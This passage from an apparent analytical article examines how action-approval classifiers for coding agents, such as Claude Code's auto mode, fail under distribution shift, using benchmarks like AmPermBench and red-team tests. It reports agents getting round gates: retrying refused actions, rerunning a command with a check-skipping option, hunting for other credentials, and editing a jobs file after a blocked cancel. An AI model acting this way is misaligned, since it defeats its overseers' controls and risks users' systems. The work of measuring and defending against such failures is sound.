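$$m_{\text{new}} = \sum_k q_k m_k \;\le\; \sum_k \rho\, p_k m_k = \rho\, m_{\text{old}}.$$

In the example, force-pushes rise from 10% to 50% of risky actions, so $\rho = 5$ and the new miss rate is at most 10%. It would reach 10% only if every miss in the test had been a force-push.

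The derivation assumes that the miss rate for each kind of action stays fixed. This assumption is safe if each kind is one action in one context and the classifier has not changed. The miss rate for a broad kind such as "deletions" could change if the AI moves from deleting branches to deleting databases.

For the bound to be useful, the miss rate before the shift must also be low. With $\rho = 5$, a miss rate of 17% gives a bound of 85%. A miss rate of 29.7%, the upper end of the interval for Anthropic's 52 actions, gives a bound above 100%, which is uninformative.

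The bound fails for actions that never occurred in the test distribution. Their old share is zero, and no finite $\rho$ times zero covers a positive new share. Total variation distance can handle this case. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_B |P(B) - Q(B)|.$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the old and new distributions of risky actions. The actions that the classifier misses form one such set, so its probability cannot rise by more than the distance:

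$$m_{\text{new}} \le m_{\text{old}} + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Suppose a classifier misses 2% of risky actions. Then a new payroll service starts producing 5% of risky actions, and the rest keep their old proportions. The distance between the old and new distributions is 0.05, so the new miss rate is at most 2% + 5% = 7%. Even if the classifier missed every risky payroll action, the rate would be 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%.

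| Change from a test with a 2% miss rate | New miss rate | Bound from $\rho$ | Bound from total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force-pushes rise from 10% to 50% of risky actions | 6% | 10% | 42% |
| A new payroll service supplies 5% of risky actions | Up to 6.9% | None | 7% |

The ratio bound is better when familiar actions change in frequency, and the total-variation bound is better when a few actions are entirely new. Both require knowing how common each kind of *risky* action is in the new setting. Logs record how often agents run git, but not how often those commands are risky, so in practice people usually have to assume a value for $\rho$.

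### When the same command becomes risky

In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 actions are risky and the classifier misses about 3 of them. Suppose 100 of the harmless actions run a script that resets a disposable test database, and the classifier correctly allows them. At another company, the same script resets the production database. If the classifier's input does not show which database the script will reach, the classifier will allow all 100 actions there too. It then misses about 103 of 120 risky actions, so its miss rate rises from 17% to 86% even though the commands are the same.

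This is concept shift. *Shift Happens* describes it as generally hard to adapt to because the relationship between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way. Anthropic lists a similar confusion as one reason agents take dangerous actions. The agent thinks a resource is reserved for testing when other people share it.

The best-known theory of how errors carry over from one setting to another includes a term for this problem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start with a spam filter trained on one group's email and used by someone else. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their main bound is

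$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d + \lambda.$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are the overall error rates of a classifier $h$, counting misses and false alarms together. The middle term, $\tfrac{1}{2}d$, measures how much the inputs have changed. It is the largest change in how often any two classifiers in a chosen family disagree. Ben-David and colleagues use this measure because nobody can reliably estimate total variation from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. This measure also ignores differences that could not affect any classifier in the family.

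Estimating $d$ requires only unlabelled examples. Roughly, one trains another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the better it does, the larger $d$ is.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors on the two settings that any one classifier in the family can achieve. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal it, because it depends on the correct labels in the new setting. In the database example, the commands are identical at both companies, so $d$ is zero. But a classifier that receives only the command must be wrong about the reset script at one company or the other. The script makes up 1% of actions, so $\lambda$ is at least 1%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise says that a meaningful bound has to reflect differences in both labelling and inputs.

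The bound is less useful for a gate than it first appears because it applies to overall error, not to the miss rate. In the database example, overall error rises from about 0.43% to 1.43%, while the miss rate rises from 17% to 86%.

Giving the classifier more information can help. If its input identifies the database, one classifier can label actions correctly at both companies, and the move from one company to the other appears as a change in the inputs. The list of trusted systems in auto mode's prompt could supply this information for some environments, if customers keep it accurate.

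### When the agent reacts to the gate

A refusal changes what the agent does next. Suppose a classifier misses 17% of risky actions and an agent makes up to three attempts at the same harmful result. If the attempts are equally risky and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.17)^3 \approx 43\%.$$

The miss rate per attempt is still 17%, but the agent has had three attempts. That is a realistic limit, because auto mode stops an agent after three refusals in a row. The gate in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, also checks at most three proposals before the computer's state changes.

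The three attempts are probably not independent. If the agent repeats the same command and the classifier always gives the same verdict, retrying doesn't help and the chance of passing stays at 17%. If each attempt has a 17% chance of passing, the union bound limits the chance that at least one passes to 51%, the sum of the three chances. *What Can Be Enforced?* notes that this bound does not require independence, whereas multiplying the chances does.

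Refused actions differ from typical risky actions because the classifier has already caught them once. It is therefore more likely than average to catch a close copy of a refused action. A different version might pass more easily, especially if the refusal explained what was wrong.

After a refusal, agents often do something safer instead of trying again. Trębacz and colleagues report that, inside OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable way to continue after more than half of refusals. In their illustrative snapshot of seven refusals, the agent took a safer route after four and stopped to ask the user after three. OpenAI encourages this behaviour by instructing a refused agent to find a materially safer path or ask the user, and Anthropic does so by telling it not to work around the block.

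If the agent makes another risky attempt after a share $r$ of refusals, and everything else is as before, the chance of a harmful action getting through in up to three attempts is

$$m\left[1 + r(1-m) + r^2(1-m)^2\right].$$

With $m = 17\%$, this gives 43% if the agent tries again after every refusal, 25% if it tries again after 40% of refusals, and 19% if it tries again after 10%. Neither company has published $r$.

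Agents probably sometimes respond to a classifier's refusal by trying something riskier. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent got a login error and started searching for other credentials. Neither obstacle was a classifier's refusal, but both agents responded with something riskier than their original action.

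*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) counted repeated attempts at blocked actions by five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models handled simulated customer-service tasks behind a rule-based gate. When refusals included no reason, the models made 983 blocked calls for 620 distinct actions, or about 1.6 attempts per action. When refusals included the broken rule and a hint, they made 719 blocked calls for 526 distinct actions, or about 1.4 attempts per action. Explaining refusals therefore seems to reduce repetition, although the most capable coding agents may behave differently.

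### Why confidence may not warn of a shift

Many classifiers also give a probability for their chosen label. When that probability is low, a person can review the action, but this helps with unfamiliar actions only if the classifier is less confident about them.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) explains why a classifier can be confident about an input unlike its training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the picture has a feature that usually separates dogs from cats. Its confidence measures how clearly the input favours one known label over another, not how closely the input resembles the training data. A classifier trained on git commands might rely heavily on words such as "force" and "delete", so it could be very confident that a tool call to pay every employee is safe because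 the call contains neither word.

Guard models for chat are often overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For one model, WildGuard, this error ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across the sets of user prompts, so its accuracy at the same stated confidence could differ greatly between datasets. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers it tested, also had a high rate of wrong answers with over 90% confidence on held-out benchmarks.

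In remote sensing, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. The benefit shrank to zero as the distribution shift became more severe, and for the most overconfident models the remaining predictions were less accurate than the full set. The same could happen with agent actions, but we can't infer the size of the effect from this experiment.

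A classifier's output sometimes makes distribution shift obvious. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used a conformal method, which returns the set of labels that remain plausible at a chosen error level. Empty sets should be rare on familiar data, but for traffic from a different dataset, 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. Two of the models still chose the right label 77% to 78% of the time, so the share of empty sets did not show how much accuracy they had lost.

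A separate model can also learn to predict a guardrail's mistakes. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained such models on some datasets and tested them on one left out of training. The most consistent methods were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate at judging whether the guardrail was right than a baseline that assumed it always was. Some signs of error therefore remain useful on a new dataset, even if the guardrail's own confidence is a poor guide.

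Another approach is to compare the distribution of a classifier's latest scores with that of a reference sample and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, did this with a window of 100 scores and detected 86.8% of artificial shifts, after about 40 inputs on average. But the shifted inputs were mostly harmful prompts and the reference sample was harmless, so Leong describes the result as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A classifier's accuracy can fall from 95% to 80% with no error signal if new inputs aren't labeled.

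For an agent gate, if risky actions become ten times as common, the scores will change and such a monitor could easily issue a warning, even though both error rates stay the same. In the database example, the monitor could miss a real problem, because the miss rate reaches 86% while the inputs and scores stay the same.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. A gate could send flagged actions to a person even when the classifier labels them safe. One common method measures how far the model's internal representation of an input lies from those of the training examples. Another uses perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the text a low probability.

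*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps guard models. Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a kind of failure that the data doesn't cover, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted set and tested them on seven kinds of failure they had left out. In one, a tool call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. Every call in the training data had succeeded and was labelled "safe", so the guard model classified the false claim as safe too.

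Adding the two detection methods to a guard model raised average recall from 39% to 45%. That was a larger gain than Feng and colleagues got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters, but the combined system still missed more than half of the failures. The methods may also raise extra false alarms on conversations that are unfamiliar but harmless. Developers can add harmless new cases to the training data, but only after those cases have appeared.

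Li and colleagues argue that the usual methods have a deeper problem, because a model can represent unfamiliar inputs in much the same way as familiar ones. They trained an image model to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training examples. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model had not needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly. Larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

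Detecting out-of-distribution inputs also has mathematical limits. If the old and new distributions overlap, some inputs could have come from either, and no detector can always be right about them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that detection can be impossible to learn even when the distributions do not overlap. Any finite training set has gaps, and an input that falls into one could be a rare familiar case or something new. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) also proves several impossibility theorems, but it gives conditions under which detection can be learned and finds that some assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice.

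A gate can always recognise a new tool, such as a payroll service, by comparing its name with a list of known tools. Recognising an unfamiliar use of a familiar tool, such as the shell, is much harder. Even a perfect detector of new inputs would not flag the database script, because its input is not new.

### How the same shifts affect written rules

A sound rule set misses no risky actions, even when the frequencies of actions change or attempts are repeated, but a new tool or a changed environment can make it unsound.

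Sankar and colleagues built a gate, LeanGuard, and proved that every call it allows satisfies its written policy. The proof does not depend on how often any call occurs. In the customer-service tests, agents without the gate carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With the gate, none of the five models carried out any.

The guarantee holds only if the policy is right, LeanGuard receives accurate facts about the environment, and every consequential call passes through LeanGuard. A shift can break any of these conditions. If a company changed what "confirmed" means in its order database, LeanGuard could still apply its rules perfectly and allow the wrong refunds.

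LeanGuard stops calls to tools whose effects it cannot model, including general shell commands. These calls made up 13% of those it stopped during simulated attacks. A learned classifier has no such default unless its developers add one, so its label for a new tool depends on what the tool resembles in the classifier's training data.

A sound gate can still become much less useful when the mix of tasks changes. In the attack benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read data but not to change it. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, agents completed about 75% of harmless tasks with or without LeanGuard. Across all seven areas tested, LeanGuard reduced completion from 53.1% to 12.5%. An operator who tested this policy on telecom tasks alone would greatly underestimate how many harmless tasks it prevents agents from completing.

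Distribution shift can raise the miss rate of unsound rules, just as it can for a learned classifier. AgentTrust's rules missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions in its larger test. Fixed rules either always or never miss a given command in a given context. If the commands they miss became five times as common among dangerous actions, the miss rate would therefore rise to 32%, the full fivefold increase that the ratio bound allows.

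## Error rates of a deployed coding-agent classifier on new workloads

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's auto mode had a 17% miss rate on overeager actions and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, based on its own employees' sessions. In April, researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich tested it on a quite different workload of deliberately ambiguous requests and measured a miss rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

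### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built the benchmark AmPermBench from four routine operations tasks: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services, and deleting old files from a storage service. Each task includes items the agent may change and similar ones it must leave alone. For example, the agent may cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`, which has the same ticket number.

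The wording of the request varies in three ways.

| What varies | Levels | One end of the scale | The other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the instruction is | 4 | "Cancel the stale job" | The job "could use attention" |
| How many items the description could match | 4 | One named job | The stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers |
| How much is at stake | 2 | A development queue | A production queue |

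This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 prompts for each task and 128 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each prompt once, in an isolated container with auto mode on. The operations commands were stand-ins that recorded the agent's attempted changes. One session timed out, and the others produced 253 actions that would have changed something.

Ji and colleagues fixed a list of authorised items in advance for each prompt and counted an action as unsafe if it affected anything not on the list. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, compared the actions with the lists. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with Claude Opus on 44 (88%).

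When Ji and colleagues reversed the six disputed labels, the miss rate fell only from 81.0% to 79.6%. This is a weak check, because six disagreements in 50 would mean about 30 in 253 at the same rate. But even if all 30 were allowed actions that the model had wrongly labelled unsafe, the miss rate would still be 76%.

| Task | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 (53.1%) | 6 of 57 (10.5%) |
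| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 (92.9%) | 1 of 4 (25.0%) |
| Deleting branches | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 (75.0%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| All tasks | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The storage task accounted for 84 of the 142 unsafe actions, so it has a large effect on the overall miss rate. Auto mode missed 37 of the other 58, or 64%. The false-alarm rate for restarts is probably an overestimate, because the agent often retried a blocked restart and each attempt counted as a separate action.

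Ji and colleagues also ran the 128 prompts without auto mode. The agent completed 38 tasks safely, compared with 42 with auto mode. Service restarts accounted for five extra successes, which Ji and colleagues attribute to auto mode blocking unauthorised restarts. But auto mode correctly blocked only one unsafe restart in the test, so blocking can't explain most of the gain. With a single run per prompt, ordinary variation between runs could easily produce a difference of four tasks.

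### Edits that never reach the classifier

Of the 142 unsafe actions, 51 were file edits inside the project directory, which auto mode allows without review. The other 91 reached the classifier, which allowed 64 of them.

Let $c$ be coverage and $m_c$ the classifier's miss rate on the risky actions that reach it. Every risky action that skips the classifier is a miss, so the miss rate of the whole system is

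$$m = c\,m_c + (1 - c).$$

Here $c = 91/142 = 64.1\%$ and $m_c = 64/91 = 70.3\%$, which gives

$$m = 0.641 \times 0.703 + 0.359 = 0.451 + 0.359 = 81.0\%.$$

By this formula, a system with the same coverage and a perfect classifier would still miss 35.9% of the unsafe actions. With a classifier that missed 17% of the unsafe actions it reviewed, the system would miss 46.8%. If every edit were sent to the existing classifier, and it judged edits as well as it judged commands, the system's miss rate would fall to 70.3%.

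All but two of the 51 unsafe edits came from the storage task. The containers stored the simulated services' records in ordinary files inside the project directory. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited those files instead. In one example from Ji and colleagues, auto mode blocked an unauthorised command to cancel a job but allowed an edit that removed the same job from `jobs.json`.

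This problem may be less common outside the benchmark. Removing a line from a local file does not delete anything from a real storage service, so an agent without the right command would have to find another way or give up. However, some teams keep the configuration of live systems in project files, and software may apply each change automatically. Anthropic's reason for the exemption is version control, which helps only if someone reviews the edit before it takes effect.

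Anthropic's current documentation of permission modes says that edits in the working directory still skip the classifier unless they touch a protected path. Protected paths include git's internal files, shell start-up scripts and most of Claude Code's own settings, but not files such as `jobs.json`.

The classifier also checks commits and pushes for some harmful changes, such as a deployment script that would send a secret somewhere new. This can catch a bad edit before it leaves the developer's machine, but not one that takes effect as soon as the agent saves the file.

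Some of the current rules for commands closely match AmPermBench's tasks. For example, auto mode now blocks changes to a shared cluster that go beyond the resource the user named. The current version might therefore do much better on the 91 actions that reached the classifier, but only rerunning the test would show how much better.

### Why the 81% and the 17% are not comparable

Ji and colleagues decline to compare their miss rate with Anthropic's, concluding that the two rates reflect different workloads and don't contradict each other. Anthropic's 52 actions were cases where an agent happened to go too far during ordinary work. AmPermBench puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side to test the boundary between them.

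The 81% figure also includes actions that the classifier never reviewed. Of the 91 actions it did review, it missed 64, or 70.3%, which is more comparable to the 17% in Anthropic's test. Sampling error is unlikely to explain that gap. If the reviewed actions were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for their miss rate would be 60.3% to 78.7%, far above the 9.4% to 29.7% for Anthropic's test.

The error rate rose by about 53 percentage points, from 17% to 70.3%. If the classifier and the meaning of "risky" were the same in both tests, these estimates imply a total-variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two workloads, which is too large to result from a modest change in the mix of familiar actions.

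AmPermBench and Anthropic define "risky" slightly differently. AmPermBench counts the same jobs as authorised targets whether the user asks the agent to cancel them or says that they "could use attention". Anthropic's policy requires clearer permission, and its classifier is supposed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Auto mode may therefore have been right, under its own rules, to block some of the 22 actions that AmPermBench labelled safe.

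This defence is weaker for the misses. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Anthropic says auto mode would block that action, because the user may have meant another job and the one chosen could belong to someone else. Anthropic also expects auto mode to stop an agent from deleting remote branches based on a vague request. AmPermBench contains many variations on these two mistakes, and auto mode allowed more than half of them.

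#### Did the classifier recognise unauthorised actions?

Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier blocked 27 of 91 unsafe ones (29.7%) and 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%), so on this workload as a whole its verdicts carried almost no information about whether the user had authorised an action. Retries of blocked restarts inflate the rate for safe actions, and the classifier did somewhat better on job cancellation, where it blocked 15 of 30 unsafe actions and 6 of 17 safe ones. Still, this failure to discriminate seems more serious than the miss rate alone, because a classifier could lower its miss rate by blocking more of everything, without getting any better at distinguishing unsafe actions from safe ones.

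Missing information probably explains part of this. The classifier does not receive the results of the agent's calls, which may be the only evidence of who owns a job. Ji and colleagues similarly say that verifying authorisation would require knowledge of the environment.

The classifier responded to signs of danger. It blocked 11.9% of unsafe actions in the low-stakes versions of the tasks and 25.3% in the high-stakes versions. But its false-alarm rate rose even more, from 9.2% to 34.8%. A cancellation looks more serious in a production queue, even when the user asked for it.

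Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier also reacts to batch operations and misses precise ones. Its miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest. The reported 95% intervals for these rates, 83.3% to 100% and 65.6% to 88.9%, overlap between 83.3% and 88.9%, although Ji and colleagues describe them as non-overlapping.

Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so an interval for the difference would be a better test. But the mix of tasks also changes between the two ends of the scale, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, and the storage task supplies more of the unsafe actions at the broad end. Within job cancellation, the miss rate showed no trend across the three broader levels, at 57%, 46% and 58%. It is plausible that auto mode misses precise actions more often, but this test gives little support for that.

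### Later tests by other researchers

Several studies have since examined related questions, though none of those described here repeats AmPermBench's measurement.

The same research group's much larger follow-up benchmark, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode using 69 operations tasks and 2,208 prompts. A fixed program, rather than a language model, scored the results. The simulated commands also behaved much more like real ones than those in the earlier benchmark, which gave agents less reason to edit records by hand. Across five combinations of agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted affected the wrong target or went beyond the intended scope.

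Approval was off in all of these runs, so the study did not measure auto mode's error rates. The results do suggest that ambiguous instructions regularly lead agents to propose unauthorised actions, which makes AmPermBench's workload look less artificial. Most wrong-target errors came from references that could match several items. Agents were hardly more reluctant to act when there were signs that an operation would have wide or irreversible effects.

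*Shall We Approve?* tests auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier's model instead of an Anthropic model. The first test used 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request naively causes harm. The second used 102 tasks in which the tool the user asks for secretly deletes or overwrites a file.

| | No approval | Auto mode | Approver that receives observed effects, inside Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
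| Harm in 682 tasks with risky requests | 19.7% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Harm in 102 tasks with hidden effects | 71.6% | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Harmless versions of the 102 tasks blocked | – | 3.9% | 2.0% |

The harm rates include tasks in which the agent never attempted anything harmful, so they are not miss rates. The runs without approval used a program other than Claude Code, and other differences between the two programs may explain part of the drop from 19.7% to 14.8%.

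The last two columns make a fairer comparison because both come from runs inside Claude Code with the same agent and approver model. The main difference is that one approver judged the text of a command, while the other received a report of what the command had done in a sandbox. On tasks with hidden effects, the report reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%, so the model could evidently recognise most of these harms once it had the relevant facts.

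All of these tasks involve shell commands, so they don't test the exemption for file edits. They also don't show the miss rate of the models Anthropic uses.

Testing a classifier inside a finished product is also difficult because the classifier sees only the calls that the product's agent issues. *Ajar* (2026), which compares several defences for agents, could test auto mode only by getting Claude Code's agent to issue particular calls, and the agent did not always comply. If agents avoid the most dangerous calls, the measured error rate excludes them. The rate also depends on how the request reaches the agent. When the instruction to make a call came in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, which fits its policy of treating a specific request as permission.

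### Planted commands and human reviewers

Anthropic published new tests in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its individual and team plans. For the largest, which compared auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

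Anthropic reports that the testers refused the command in 143 sessions, while auto mode blocked it in 937. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. By subtraction, the testers and auto mode both rejected 137 commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
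| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode's miss rate was 11.0%, and the testers' was 86.4%. Requiring approval from both would still have missed 110 commands, a miss rate of 10.4%. Adding one of these reviewers to auto mode would therefore have lowered the miss rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

Auto mode almost certainly did better than these testers on these commands, with 800 disagreements in its favour and 6 against. It is less clear how well the result applies to other reviewers, because the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk and probably paid less attention than a developer would on a production system. Their attention also declined, with refusals of dangerous commands falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

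In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that real users are not very attentive either. But most requests are harmless, so the approval rate does not show how many dangerous commands users let through. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, but the August study does not measure how such people perform.

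The 11.0% is also a rate for commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous, whereas most of the labels in AmPermBench depended on ownership and the exact scope of permission. As expected, auto mode missed far fewer of the clearly dangerous commands, although the classifier had also changed between April and August.

If all 1,053 commands were independent examples, the 95% interval for the miss rate would be 9.3% to 13.1%. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If the vendor showed the same few commands to many testers, the interval should be wider. The study also gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode, so readers can't tell whether the classifier had simply become stricter.

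### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was, on a ten-point scale, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 was roughly the level of deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored at least 7 and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

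Users chose which mode to use, so the comparison was not randomised. Someone working on a production system might prefer manual approval because mistakes there do more damage. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both forms of review worked equally well. Differences in users' experience, models or session length could also affect the result.

Looking only at flagged sessions is also a problem because the rate of harm among them depends on how many harmless sessions are flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious unintended harm, and the safety systems flag all 63 along with some harmless ones. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions, the rate of harm among those is 63/1,000 = 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, it is 63/2,625 = 2.4%. These rates match the percentages Anthropic published, even though auto mode prevented no harm in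 this example.

This could happen if, for example, an attempt that auto mode blocks is enough to get a session flagged. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic does not describe how the flagging works or give the number of sessions in each group. It reports that the difference held at every severity level it tested, which makes a fluke at one threshold less likely but doesn't rule out selection effects. Randomly assigning a mode to each new session, if users agreed, would give much stronger evidence, as would comparing harm among all sessions in each mode.

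### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then ran the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic.

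On this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If $m$ is the old miss rate on some set of attacks and the same proportions apply, the new one is

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,m + 0.02\,(1 - m).$$

For an old miss rate of 12%, the formula gives 7.8%, close to the reported result. When $m$ is below about 3.8%, the formula gives a higher miss rate than before. A change that greatly reduces misses on difficult attacks could therefore slightly increase them on a workload that the classifier already handled well. Whether those proportions hold elsewhere is unknown, but the possible increase is a good reason to rerun the older tests after every change.

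Keeping the second set secret prevented Anthropic from tuning the classifier to those attacks. Anthropic takes the result as evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks, which is reasonable for attacks of the same kind. Both sets came from the same company in the same short project, so they provide much less evidence about attacks others might devise. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks are more malicious than anything its models would do unprompted.

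Anthropic does not report the number of attacks or the change in false alarms. Without the false-alarm figure, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from distinguishing risky actions from safe ones more accurately rather than from blocking more actions overall.

### No successes in 720 attempts

For the last of the August tests, Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not received in advance. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

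The 720 attempts included repeated runs of the same scenarios against the same models. If a scenario fails against a model once, it will probably fail again, so nine more attempts add much less information than nine new scenarios would. Statisticians call such related observations a cluster. The 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 3/720, or 0.4%, only if all the attempts were independent.

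Consider the extreme case in which every scenario either always works or never does. The nine repeats then add nothing, and the test amounts to 72 scenarios with no successes. The upper limit becomes

$$1 - 0.05^{1/72} \approx 4.1\%,$$

which is ten times as high.

Repeats are more useful when an attack works only some of the time. Suppose a share $s$ of all scenarios is vulnerable, and each attempt at a vulnerable scenario succeeds with probability $p$. The chance that ten attempts at a vulnerable scenario include at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^{10}$. The chance of no success in any of the 72 scenarios is therefore

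$$\left(1 - s\left[1 - (1-p)^{10}\right]\right)^{72}.$$

Setting this to 5% gives the largest plausible value of $s$ for each $p$. Multiplying that by $p$ gives the upper limit on the average success rate.

| Chance of success per attempt in a vulnerable scenario | Upper limit on the share of vulnerable scenarios | Upper limit on the average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
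| 10% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 43% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% upper limit is right only if vulnerability is widespread and each attack almost never works. No attacks succeeded in the test, so we can't tell whether successes cluster, and therefore which row applies. The first row is the cautious choice, and it puts the upper limit nearer 4% than 0.4%. Even this assumes that the 72 scenarios are independent and representative. If many are variations on one idea, the limit should be higher still.

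The actions in AmPermBench are also clustered, since one prompt can lead to several. Ji and colleagues accounted for this with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole prompts at random from the original 128 and recalculating the miss rate each time. This gave an interval of 73.8% to 87.4%, only slightly wider than the 73.7% to 86.6% from treating the 142 unsafe actions as independent.

However, the 128 prompts all come from four tasks, whose miss rates range from 53% to 93%. The published interval is based on resampling prompts, so it shows only how the miss rate might vary with other prompts for the same tasks. A prediction for a fifth task would rest on a sample of four tasks, and the interval does not include that uncertainty.

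#### How much did auto mode contribute?

Trajectory Labs also ran the Claude models with auto mode and its other safeguards switched off, and the average attack success rate was still only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models and 720 attempts per model, it is 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted almost every attack on their own, so auto mode had hardly anything to stop. The zero success rate with the safeguards on is therefore good evidence about the whole system on these scenarios, but it is very little evidence about the classifier's miss rate.

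In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% without it, so Auto-review may have made a substantial difference there. These figures do not establish which company has the better classifier, because the underlying models differed so much in how often they followed the injected instructions. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

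The scenarios had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to the defences. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that a security researcher later claimed an 80% success rate against auto mode with an attack outside the tested set.

### From Claude Code to other apps

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the same notice, the data published in August is specific to Claude Code.

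Error rates measured on coding may not carry over to general office work. Many people's documents lack the version control that software projects usually have. An office app might also send messages, share files or change calendars much more often than a coding agent. If most of the risky actions in such an app never occurred in the coding tests, the total-variation bound would allow almost any miss rate. Anthropic says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products. This may well help, but Anthropic gives no error rates for the other apps.

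In Claude Code, "auto mode" can refer to more than one classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions let users choose the model that reviews actions, and in many sessions a check on Anthropic's servers replaces the usual classifier requests. A miss rate measured with one configuration may not hold for another, even on the same actions.

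## Error rates of guard models on unfamiliar agents, tools and tasks

Researchers can study distribution shift more easily in guard models than in finished products, because they can train a guard model themselves and choose what to leave out of the training data. But even without shift, a guard model can do badly on a new test because the underlying model is too weak for the task, the test defines "unsafe" differently, or the threshold is set badly.

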